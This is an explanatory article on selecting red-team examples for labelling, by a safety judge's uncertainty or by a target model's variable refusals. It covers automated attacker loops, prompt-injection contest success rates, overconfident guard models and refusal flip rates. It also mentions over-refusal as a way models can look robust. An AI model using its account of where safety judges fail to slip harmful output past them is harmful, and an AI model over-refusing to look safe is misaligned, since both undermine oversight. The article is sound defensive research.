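# Choosing Red-Team Examples by the Judge's Uncertainty or by the Target's

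## The selection problem in red teaming

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find its failures before other people do. An attack on a language model is usually a prompt, written by a person or another model, meant to draw out a response the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime or a user's private data. Automated attackers now write such prompts much faster than people can read the responses. A red team therefore needs a selection rule, a score used to decide which prompts or responses go to human experts for labelling or into the next round of training.

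Two selection rules are easy to confuse because both favour uncertain cases. One picks responses that the judge is unsure how to classify, where the judge is the classifier or language model that decides whether a response is harmful. The other picks prompts that the target, the model under attack, sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with across repeated attempts. A prompt can meet the second rule without producing any response that meets the first. For example, if the target refuses half the time and complies blatantly the other half, the judge may be sure of every verdict.

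### One round of the loop

A round begins with a pool of candidate prompts. Here x is one prompt and y is a response that the target gives to it. The target samples its text with some randomness, so it can give a different y to the same x each time. Each sampled response is called a rollout. The judge reads x and y and returns a verdict v, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Most judges compute a probability q that the response is harmful and compare it with a threshold. A separate variable, h, is 1 if the response really is harmful and 0 if it is not. Careful human experts judge h most accurately, but they can read only a small part of the pool. At the end of the round, the developer retrains the target, the judge or both on the results.

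The harmful rate p(x) is the share of a prompt's rollouts for which h = 1. If 6 of 20 rollouts are harmful, the estimate of p(x) is 0.3. In practice, teams seldom have h for 20 rollouts, so they average v instead, and the judge's mistakes affect the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a prompt that the target always handles safely will have an estimated harmful rate of about 0.05.

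Some loops use no human labels. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), an attacker model writes x, the target answers with y, and a toxicity classifier returns q, which also serves as the attacker's reward. If q reaches a set threshold, x goes into a dataset of successful attacks. At fixed intervals, the developers fine-tune the target on that dataset and reset the attacker to its starting weights so that it has to look for new weaknesses. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retrains the attacker, target and judge in turn, using a majority vote among other models to label the judge's training data.

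The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses human labels to check its automated verdicts. Red-teaming staff labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand, and a set-up of three automated evaluators agreed with them on 89.0%, leaving about 66 disagreements. At least 400 of the 600 came from a sample balanced between apparent successes and apparent failures, so the agreement rate may not hold for a raw stream of attacks, in which successes are much rarer.

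When the target learns, the retraining step is a form of adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly expose a model to inputs designed to make it fail and train it to respond well to them. In *Active Attacks*, the target is instructed to write a refusal to each collected prompt and then trains on the pairs of prompt and refusal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a version in which attacker and defenders train at the same time. The attacker earns reward for a valid failure, and the defenders earn it for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. Rewarding task completion matters because a model can look robust simply by refusing more, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal). OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6, reasoning that human red teams cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that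 training needs. Similarly, OpenAI had earlier updated the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas with a newly trained model after its automated red team found a new class of attacks.

### A hundred thousand candidates, five hundred labels

A red team might have a pool of 100,000 responses but only enough money for 500 expert labels, one for every 200 responses. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) puts the price of oncologists' time at up to $500 an hour. At that price, and at ten responses an hour, 500 labels would cost $25,000 and labeling the whole pool would cost $5 million.

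Suppose that 3% of the responses are truly harmful. Public competitions suggest that this is a reasonable order of magnitude. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts against 13 models, or 3.2%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts in an earlier contest, or roughly 3.4%. If 3% of the pool is harmful, labeling 500 responses at random will find about 15 harmful ones and miss about 2,985.

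The judge can evaluate every response, but its errors add up over a large pool. In a pool of 100,000 responses, 3,000 of them harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 2,700 real failures and 4,850 false alarms. Nearly two flags in three would be wrong, and 300 real failures would pass as safe. The experts can check only about one flag in fifteen, so they still need a rule for choosing which ones.

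People can also choose which examples get judged. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, participants saw the target's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the rate across all attempts. No judge scored the other 204,000 or so, so nobody knows how many successful attacks the participants overlooked.

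### Four purposes

Which 500 examples to choose depends on what the labels are for. A team may want to find failures, train the target, train the judge, or estimate how often the target fails, and there is no reason to expect one rule to be best for all four.

Finding failures requires responses that are likely to be harmful, preferably in different ways, since fifty variants of one attack reveal far fewer than fifty distinct failures. The natural starting point is to take the responses with the highest q. A response that the judge scores at 0.5 is less likely to be harmful than one it scores at 0.95, provided the scores track actual harmfulness.

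If the aim is to train the target, a prompt's value depends on how the target currently responds to it. If the target already refuses safely in every rollout, there is little to correct. The judge's difficulty in classifying a response is at best indirect evidence of the prompt's value, because a response can be hard to classify when it is close to the limit of what the policy allows, even if the target would give much the same answer every time.

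A judge, by contrast, learns most from responses it judges wrongly, and learns little from a dramatic failure it already judges correctly with confidence. In this case, the uncertainty used to choose examples at least belongs to the model that will be retrained. But the labels must come from a source other than the judge, or training will only reinforce its existing verdicts.

Estimating a failure rate pulls in yet another direction, because the labelled cases have to stand for the whole pool. If experts label the 500 hardest responses and find 45% of them harmful, that says next to nothing about the other 99,500. A random sample avoids the problem, and it can be combined with the judge's cheap verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a correction that, in the present notation, reads:

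estimated failure rate = (average of v over the pool) − (average of v − h over the labelled sample)

The imaginary judge above flags 7.55% of the pool. In a typical random sample of 500, it would flag about 38 responses while the experts would find 15 harmful, so it overcounts by 23, or 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting 4.6 points from 7.55% gives 2.95%, close to the true 3%. This works because the random sample shows how much the judge overcounts on average across the pool, whereas a sample of hard cases would give a different figure.

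Even so, random selection is not always best. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) splits the pool into bands by the judge's confidence, estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates within each band, and weights the bands by their size. Because of this weighting, the bands where the judge is less confident can get extra labels without distorting the overall estimate. The banded estimator had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative tested. Unell and colleagues study a related problem, how well a judge's scores track human ones, and choose a subset on which the judge agrees with other models as much as it does on the full pool. This reduced estimation error by 18.7% on average compared with random selection. Both methods relate the labelled cases back to the full pool, whereas averaging over the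 500 most uncertain responses does not.

### Uncertainty sampling

The idea of labelling the doubtful cases comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model helps choose its own training data. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, addressed nearly the same sampling problem that a modern red team faces. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class of interest and there is money for 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no member of the class. Their remedy, uncertainty sampling, begins by training an initial classifier and applying it to every unlabelled text. A person labels the few texts on which the classifier is least certain, the classifier is retrained on all the labels so far, and the process repeats.

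The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives it for any number of classes, and for the two classes harmful and harmless it becomes:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If the judge gives one response q = 0.55 and another q = 0.95, the entropies are 0.99 and 0.29 bits, so uncertainty sampling sends the first to the expert. A response with q = 0.05 also scores 0.29, because entropy depends on how close q is to 0.5 and not on which class the judge favors. Settles notes that with only two classes, the other common measures, such as the margin between the two probabilities, produce the same ranking, since they all select the case nearest to 0.5.

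A one-dimensional example from *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of MIT course notes, shows why this can save so many labels. The task is to find the point on a line where one class gives way to the other. Always asking about the most doubtful point is a binary search and takes about six rounds, while asking about random points takes close to 100. Lewis and Gale also found large savings on real text, which is messier. They trained classifiers to recognise ten rare categories of news story from titles alone. On film box-office stories, 999 labels chosen mostly by uncertainty gave an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.70, against 0.65 for training on all 319,463 titles. They acknowledge that the small set probably did better because of a weakness in how their method handled large ones.

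Lewis and Gale also tested the obvious alternative, relevance sampling, which means labelling the texts that the classifier rates most likely to belong to the category. It reached only 0.48 on the box-office stories and did clearly worse in nine of the ten categories. They still consider it reasonable for someone who mainly wants to see relevant texts and cares less about the final classifier. Red teaming has the same distinction between finding failures and training a judge. They also noted that estimating how good the classifier has become would need new methods, because the labelled sample is no longer random.

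In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on language technology and found that uncertainty sampling was still the dominant strategy in 33 recent annotation projects.

### When the labeller is also in doubt

The method assumes that the model whose uncertainty picks the examples is also the model that will learn from them, and that the person labelling them knows the answer. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) follow this arrangement in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*. They use a small classifier to sort posts into safety categories, select posts by the classifier's entropy, have a person label them, and retrain the same classifier. Settles notes that the field commonly assumes labellers are correct, but that real ones tire and make mistakes. Some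 cases are hard for both people and machines, and asking again may not help.

The assumption fails in red teaming in two ways. When the target is the model to be retrained, the judge's entropy doesn't measure the target's uncertainty. And in a loop without human labels, the judge labels the same examples it is uncertain about. If its probabilities are accurate and a team selects 500 responses with q close to 0.5, about half of the judge's verdicts on them will be wrong, so the team will train on about 250 false labels. With 500 responses at a q of 0.95, about 25 would be false. Uncertainty sampling therefore collects the most informative labels when an expert supplies them, but the least reliable ones when the judge does.

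The judge can also be wrong when it gives a definite verdict. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services system, with the language model Opus 4.8 scoring many of the outcomes. One author read 274 cases that had been credited as successes but had suspicious written rationales. In all 274, the attack had not achieved its goal. Because the cases were selected for suspicion, they don't give an overall error rate. The team also trained a small classifier on Opus's labels, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. Liu and colleagues stress that this agreement measures similarity to the judge, not accuracy.

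### Calibration

Everything above that treats q as a real probability depends on calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence means the probability of the verdict the judge gives, so q = 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "harmless". Suppose a judge issues 100 verdicts at 95% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 95 are correct. If only 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and a team that accepts the verdicts without review gets 30 false labels instead of the expected 5.

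Expected calibration error condenses this into one number. Sort the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Add to the 100 verdicts above another 300 at 60% confidence, of which 186 are right, or 62%. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.02, the weights are a quarter and three quarters, and the ECE is 0.0625 + 0.015 = 0.0775.

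Uncertainty sampling uses only the order of the cases, so it can work even when the judge's ECE is bad. The verdicts at 95% confidence are still right more often than those at 60%, so ranking by entropy still puts the more error-prone ones first. The ranking becomes unreliable when overconfidence is uneven. If one style of attack draws confident wrong verdicts and ordinary prompts do not, entropy puts that style at the bottom of the list, and experts never see its failures. Uncertainty sampling can also fail when the ECE is perfect. A judge that reports 90% confidence in every verdict and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero, but its entropy is the same for every response, so the team is choosing at random.

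## What the judge's uncertainty measures

A judge's uncertainty about a response can show up as a score near the threshold, a verdict that changes when someone reruns the judge on the same text, or disagreement within a panel of judges. A response can be uncertain by one of these measures but not by another.

### Scores, reruns and panels

The score needs only one run. A language model acting as judge writes its verdict as a word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Just before writing it, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every word it might write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits z of the two verdict words into a probability of harm:

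q = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

The distance |q − t| between the judge's score q and the threshold t measures uncertainty, with smaller distances meaning more doubt. At the usual threshold of 0.5, this gives the same ranking as entropy. At a threshold of 0.3, the rankings differ because entropy is still highest for scores near 0.5, while the verdicts easiest to change are those with scores near 0.3.

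Some commercial models don't provide logits, so teams ask the judge to state its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared stated confidence with logit-based confidence in six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated but worse at ranking the likely errors first. A ten-point scale also produces many ties, which makes it hard to pick 500 responses out of 100,000.

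To measure rerun instability, a team runs the judge several times on the same prompt and response and records r, the share of harmful verdicts. The flip rate, or the chance that two runs disagree, is 2r(1 − r). It is zero when every run agrees and peaks at one half when r = 0.5. The response has to stay fixed because a new one each time would add the target's variation.

If the judge writes only a label, and samples it at temperature 1 (the setting at which a model picks each word with the probability it has computed), r approaches q as reruns accumulate. The reruns then use extra compute to get a rough estimate of q, which one run already gives. In Hu's tests, agreement among five sampled answers was worse than the score at ranking errors for all six models.

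When a judge reasons in writing before its verdict, a single run can hide its uncertainty, because its reasoning can lead to a score near 0 in one run and near 1 in another. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable word and reruns should in theory match. Under the default instructions, which ask for reasoning first, an unchanged rerun altered the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. When the judge returned only a label, the outcome changed on 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts, depending on the other instructions.

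Yorke's judge was comparing quality, and its changes clustered around near-ties, so harm verdicts may well be steadier. Consistent with this, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found judges robust on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts and more fragile when they had to give a grade. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reran a safety judge three times on identical outputs and found that average scores barely moved, but averages can hide flips in opposite directions. Between two of Yorke's runs, for example, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, and the overall score changed by only about a point.

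For a panel of judges, the simplest measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the vote, which is highest when the judges split evenly. Researchers often summarise agreement over a whole dataset with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.62 between two judges of the same target's responses. Some of the disagreement in any panel comes from judges whose verdicts on the same response change from run to run. Yorke's GPT-4.1 judge had a kappa of 0.76 with its own reruns, compared with 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

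### Ambiguity, ignorance and instability

Suppose a policy forbids "instructions for violence" and a response contains a thriller scene in which a character vaguely describes how to make a weapon. The policy may not settle whether that counts. Two careful experts could disagree, and the label would depend mostly on which of them read the response. The policy is ambiguous here, and the remedy is to rewrite it.

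Now suppose the response gives clearly harmful instructions, but in slang that rarely appears in the judge's training data. Any expert who knows the slang will label the response harmful, and a judge trained on that label and a few like it can learn to recognise other harmful responses in the same slang. The judge's uncertainty in this case comes from a lack of training examples, so more labels can reduce it.

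Instability is variation in the judge's output that is unrelated to the text. It can come from random sampling or from small numerical differences in how a provider's servers process a request. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut one judge's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The remedy is to average several runs or use the score directly.

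Of these causes, only ignorance is a good reason to buy labels for the judge. Training on labels for ambiguous cases fits the judge to one reader's guess, and the judge may already get the unstable cases right on average.

A score of 0.5 looks the same whatever the cause. Rerunning the judge doesn't isolate instability either, because when an ambiguous example scores near the threshold, a tiny numerical difference can flip the verdict. Yorke's reruns changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with the widest margins.

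Judges on a panel may also disagree because they apply different policies. ShieldGemma, a guard model (a judge deployed to block harmful prompts or responses), covers only four types of harm, and it missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison. A panel that includes it will split over other harms even if every judge applies its own policy correctly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six language models on about 350 safety prompts and found that how much they disagreed varied with the criterion they were judging.

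Agreement between models doesn't rule out ambiguity in the policy. Hu asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to relabel 25 items from Aegis, a safety dataset. The models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91) but much less with the dataset's own labels (0.68 and 0.61). They may share a reading of the policy that the dataset's labels don't follow, although 25 items is a small sample.

There is also some evidence of ignorance. Liu, Huang and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak attacks by the model that wrote them and found that Llama-Guard2's calibration error was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr. They suspect that some guards were trained on responses from too narrow a range of models, a gap that more varied labels could fill. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so the individual figures are rough.

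A team can test for the causes of the judge's uncertainty on a small batch before spending the whole budget. It can rerun the judge to find unstable verdicts, then have two experts independently label the remaining doubtful cases. If the experts disagree, the policy is the likely problem. If they agree and the judge is still uncertain, more labels for cases of that kind are probably worth buying.

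### When disagreement is worth a label

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that separates the doubt a label can remove from the doubt it can't. For a panel of m judges with scores q₁ to qₘ and an average score of q̄, it becomes:

mutual information = H(q̄) − (1/m) Σ H(qᵢ)

H is the binary entropy from the previous section. The first term measures how uncertain the panel is as a whole, and the second subtracts the average uncertainty of its members.

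If two judges both score a response at 0.5, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each judge's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one judge instead scores the response at 0.99 and the other at 0.01, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each judge's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

The 0.92 bits measure how much an expert's label is expected to reveal about which judge to trust. Suppose the team initially thinks the two judges are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the expert labels the response harmful, the probability that the first judge is right rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. If the expert labels it harmless, the probability that the second judge is right rises by the same amount. When both judges give the response a 0.5 probability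 of being harmful, either label fits them equally well, so the team learns nothing about which to trust.

The entropy of the average prediction is one bit for both pairs, so ranking by it doesn't separate them. Houlsby and colleagues warn that using it alone for ranking can lead a learner to keep selecting cases near the boundary or cases with inherently noisy labels.

In their method, the "judges" are different versions of one model, weighted by how well each fits the labels collected so far. A red team could approximate this by training several copies of its judge on different samples of the same labels. Ready-made judges are a worse substitute because their policies can differ. If one guard's policy forbids a response and another's allows it, the two can return 0.99 and 0.01, and the formula still gives 0.92 bits. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*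 (2024) raises the related concern that active learning of people's moral preferences can work less well if the assumed model doesn't match how the person decides.

Instability can also inflate the score. If two judges each swing between 0.99 and 0.01 from run to run, a single run may score one at 0.99 and the other at 0.01. Averaging each judge's score over several runs brings both to about 0.5 and the mutual information to about 0. If the panel reports only verdicts, every individual entropy is zero, so any even split scores a full bit, whatever its cause. If the whole panel is confidently wrong in the same direction, the score is close to zero and the case goes unlabelled.

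### Confident mistakes

Judges can be confidently wrong. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets, covering both prompts and responses. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for classifying responses, from MD-Judge. The highest averages were about 28% on each task. On one set of test prompts, most of the scores from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Overconfidence was common, though the paper's fuller results list MD-Judge and both Aegis guards as exceptions.

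On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures cover the same prompts, most of the ECE came from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so underconfidence must account for at least 21 points. Selecting examples by this judge's uncertainty would therefore lead experts to label doubtful-looking cases that the judge already gets right.

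More recent guards still have the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guard models on seven datasets and found average ECEs from 8.75% to 25.77%. The team's own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text instead of predicting a single verdict word. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best on average at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones, had an ECE of 13.84%. The paper also reports the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, called the overconfident error rate. This rate is arguably more useful than ECE for choosing examples, because it counts the errors that uncertainty sampling is least likely to select.

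Suppose an overconfident judge gives 96,000 of 100,000 verdicts with more than 90% confidence, and 5% of those are wrong. Of the other 4,000, 35% are wrong. The confident group then contains 4,800 errors and the doubtful group 1,400. Spending 500 labels on the scores nearest 0.5 might uncover 200 errors, which is a good yield, but none of those labels would go to the confident group, which contains 77% of the errors.

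Hu's results allow a similar calculation with real models. Suppose people review the half of the items on which a model is least confident. The unreviewed half would contain about 16% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors and about 38% of OLMo-2-7B's. Reviewing a random half would leave about 50%, so selecting by confidence helps with both models, but it helps far more with Qwen2.5-32B, even though the two models have almost identical ECEs (12.6% and 12.7%).

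Some confident errors occur because the guard judges the prompt instead of the response. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each one with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The verdict should not have changed, because the response was the same. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard called the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often, WildGuard 31 points and LLaDA-Guard 6 points. Nearly every prompt in a red team's pool is an attack, so a guard with this bias will tend to flag good refusals. Rerunning the guard won't expose an error it makes every time, and a panel of guards with the same bias may all make the same error.

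### Recalibration and the ranking

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T:

ln(q′ / (1 − q′)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) / T

This T corrects the judge's score after the judge has computed it, and is separate from the sampling temperature above. A value above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, so at T = 5 a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71. Hu needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 for the six general-purpose models, and the correction cut their ECEs by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

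Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test items came from the same benchmarks. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted theirs on one small dataset, applied it to the others, and got much smaller gains. MD-Judge's average error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A red team that keeps inventing new attacks is closer to the second case.

Even a perfect temperature doesn't change which responses uncertainty sampling picks from a single binary judge. The log-odds are zero at q = 0.5 and move further from zero as q moves away from 0.5. Dividing them all by the same positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the 500 responses closest to 0.5 stay the same. The temperature does change which responses are selected by a fixed cut-off, such as labelling everything below 90% confidence, because many more responses now fall below it.

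A correction that shifts the scores can change their order by closeness to 0.5. Contextual calibration, one of the methods Liu, Huang and colleagues tested, gives the judge a blank input, treats the resulting score as the judge's built-in bias, and subtracts its log-odds from those of every other score. The original Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt and response a 73.1% probability of being safe, so the correction adds almost exactly 1 to every response's log-odds of being unsafe. The table compares that shift with a temperature of 3 on four invented scores, with each score's rank in brackets.

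| Original score | After temperature scaling, T = 3 | After adding 1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (1st) | 0.50 (1st) | 0.73 (2nd) |
| 0.30 (2nd) | 0.43 (2nd) | 0.54 (1st) |
| 0.80 (3rd) | 0.61 (3rd) | 0.92 (4th) |
| 0.10 (4th) | 0.32 (4th) | 0.23 (3rd) |

Whether the new order is better depends on whether the blank input reveals a real bias. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards that classify them, though sometimes only slightly. The exception was WildGuard, whose average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. Correcting for that raises a prompt's probability of being unsafe from 0.005 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.995, so experts would receive prompts that the guard had originally scored as almost certainly safe.

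Batch calibration estimates the bias from the average score over a batch of unlabelled texts. This is risky when failures are rare. If the average score is 0.05, calibration moves a response scored 0.05 to 0.5, and uncertainty sampling then sends the experts the most ordinary responses in the pool.

Temperature matters more for a panel, because the mutual-information score depends on how confident each judge is. Scaling by T = 5 moves the pair at 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.71 and 0.29, and their mutual information drops from 0.92 bits to about 0.14. Scaling can also change the order of the panel's cases, so a team should calibrate the judges before computing the score.

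### ProbGuard

A well-calibrated guard may be estimating the probability that an unfinished response will turn out unsafe, rather than the probability that a finished one is harmful. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard to make this prediction from the beginning of a target's response. To create the training data, they stopped a target after its first few tokens (words or pieces of words), sampled 16 continuations and had a judge label each one. If 8 of the 16 were unsafe, the guard was trained to predict 0.5.

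ProbGuard reduced average ECE by 71.9% compared with the best of 13 alternatives. But the test measured how closely each method predicted the share of unsafe continuations, and many of the alternatives were built to classify the text they were given. The result therefore isn't comparable with the guard-model ECEs above. A judge also supplied the test's labels, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses in one evaluation. If ProbGuard were perfectly calibrated to those labels, it would reproduce the judge's errors.

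A ProbGuard score of 0.5 means that the target, after its opening words, could go on to give either a harmful or a safe response. A team that used these scores for uncertainty sampling would therefore be selecting examples by the target's uncertainty, not the judge's.

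## What the target's refusal uncertainty measures

To measure a target's refusal uncertainty directly, a team sends it the same prompt many times and counts how often it complies. If c is the share of rollouts that comply, then:

refusal uncertainty = c(1 − c)

This spread is zero when the target always refuses or always complies, and it peaks at 0.25 when the target refuses half the time. Doubling the spread gives the chance that two rollouts disagree, just as 2r(1 − r) gave the chance that two runs of the judge disagree about one fixed response.

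If every refusal is safe and every compliant response is harmful, c equals the harmful rate p and the spread is p(1 − p). But some requests are harmless and some compliant responses are useless, so c and p can differ widely.

A few rollouts can easily miss the target's uncertainty. A target that complies with a prompt 10% of the time has a 66% chance of refusing four times in a row and a 12% chance of refusing 20 times in a row. Running 20 rollouts for each of 100,000 prompts would require generating 2 million responses and labelling each one as a refusal or not.

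The result also holds only for one wording and format. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so that two models had to reply in their own words, and sampled eight to ten replies to each question. With the options restored, the models picked an answer letter almost every time, even on questions they had mostly refused in the open form.

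### 876 prompts in 20 settings

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured this variation in four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, worded plainly, without jailbreak techniques. Larsen ran every request 20 times on each model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

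A prompt flipped if its 20 responses didn't all get the same label. The flip rate was 18.4% for Gemma, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, 27.3% for Llama and 27.7% for Qwen 3. Even 19 refusals and one compliant response count as a flip, with a spread of only 0.05. Larsen also called a prompt unstable if its most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts met this stricter test, so for each model, more than half of the prompts that flipped still got the same label on at least 16 responses.

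The average flip rate among five responses at a single temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama's rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%, while Qwen 3's started at 12.0% and reached 17.6% by temperature 0.3. A prompt's refusal uncertainty therefore means little without the temperature, and a red team should measure it at the temperature users will get.

Even at temperature 0, the models often gave different responses to the same prompt. Llama's five responses were identical for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%. Similarly, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that between 12% and 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. The small numerical differences that can make a judge unstable can also change one word of a target's response, which may change the words that follow.

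Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts, 20% of 30 misinformation prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts. The models fully complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time. Larsen suggests that safety training leaves it unclear whether reproducing such text is harmful. The order of the categories is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because the percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts in the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups alone, but the highest total Larsen reports for any single model is about 125.

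Some flips were only between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. When partial answers counted as refusals, it fell to 11.4%. More than half of the original flips depended on how partial answers were labeled. A team has to choose a labeling rule before it ranks prompts, because a target that alternates between refusals and partial answers is highly uncertain if partial answers count as compliance but consistent if they count as refusals.

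Larger models may behave differently, but current production models also have mixed prompts, which they refuse only some of the time. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took prompts that six such models had refused once, left out the clearly harmful ones, and sampled the rest four more times. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model drew both refusals and other responses.

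### Flips that come from the judge

Larsen checked the judge's stability on prompts whose five responses at temperature 0 were byte-identical, so any mixed labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore judge noise. The real number could be much higher, because the check covers fewer than a fifth of the prompts. If the rate were the same across all 876 prompts, noise alone would produce mixed labels on about 51 of them, although prompts with identical responses may not be typical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

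Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, and kept only those on which both judges agreed. The flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against attributing the 9.3-point drop to the judge and the remaining 17.5% to the target. The two judges can make the same mistake, and the filter keeps those errors. The filter can also remove real variation in the target. For example, if a target refuses ten times and gives ten half-answers on which the judges disagree, the filter keeps only the refusals, and the prompt looks perfectly stable.

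### Refusal openings

Some methods try to estimate refusal uncertainty with fewer rollouts. Many refusals begin with the same few phrases, so a team can compute the probability that the target's response starts with one of them, without generating the whole response.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B would open with "I can't" as a proxy for refusal. They compared it with labels of the model's full responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The proxy covered about 88% of the refusals. On a balanced sample its AUROC was 0.764, meaning a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

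This score can rank prompts, but it isn't a refusal rate. Habibi and colleagues note that the log-probabilities were low even for prompts the model refused. One of their cut-offs for predicting a refusal was about −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. With that probability as c, c(1 − c) is practically zero for a prompt on the edge of refusal. A team would first have to run rollouts on a small set of prompts to learn which scores correspond to the target refusing about half the time. An AUROC based on one label per prompt doesn't show how well the proxy would identify such prompts, because a single refusal may come from a target that always refuses or one that refuses only half the time.

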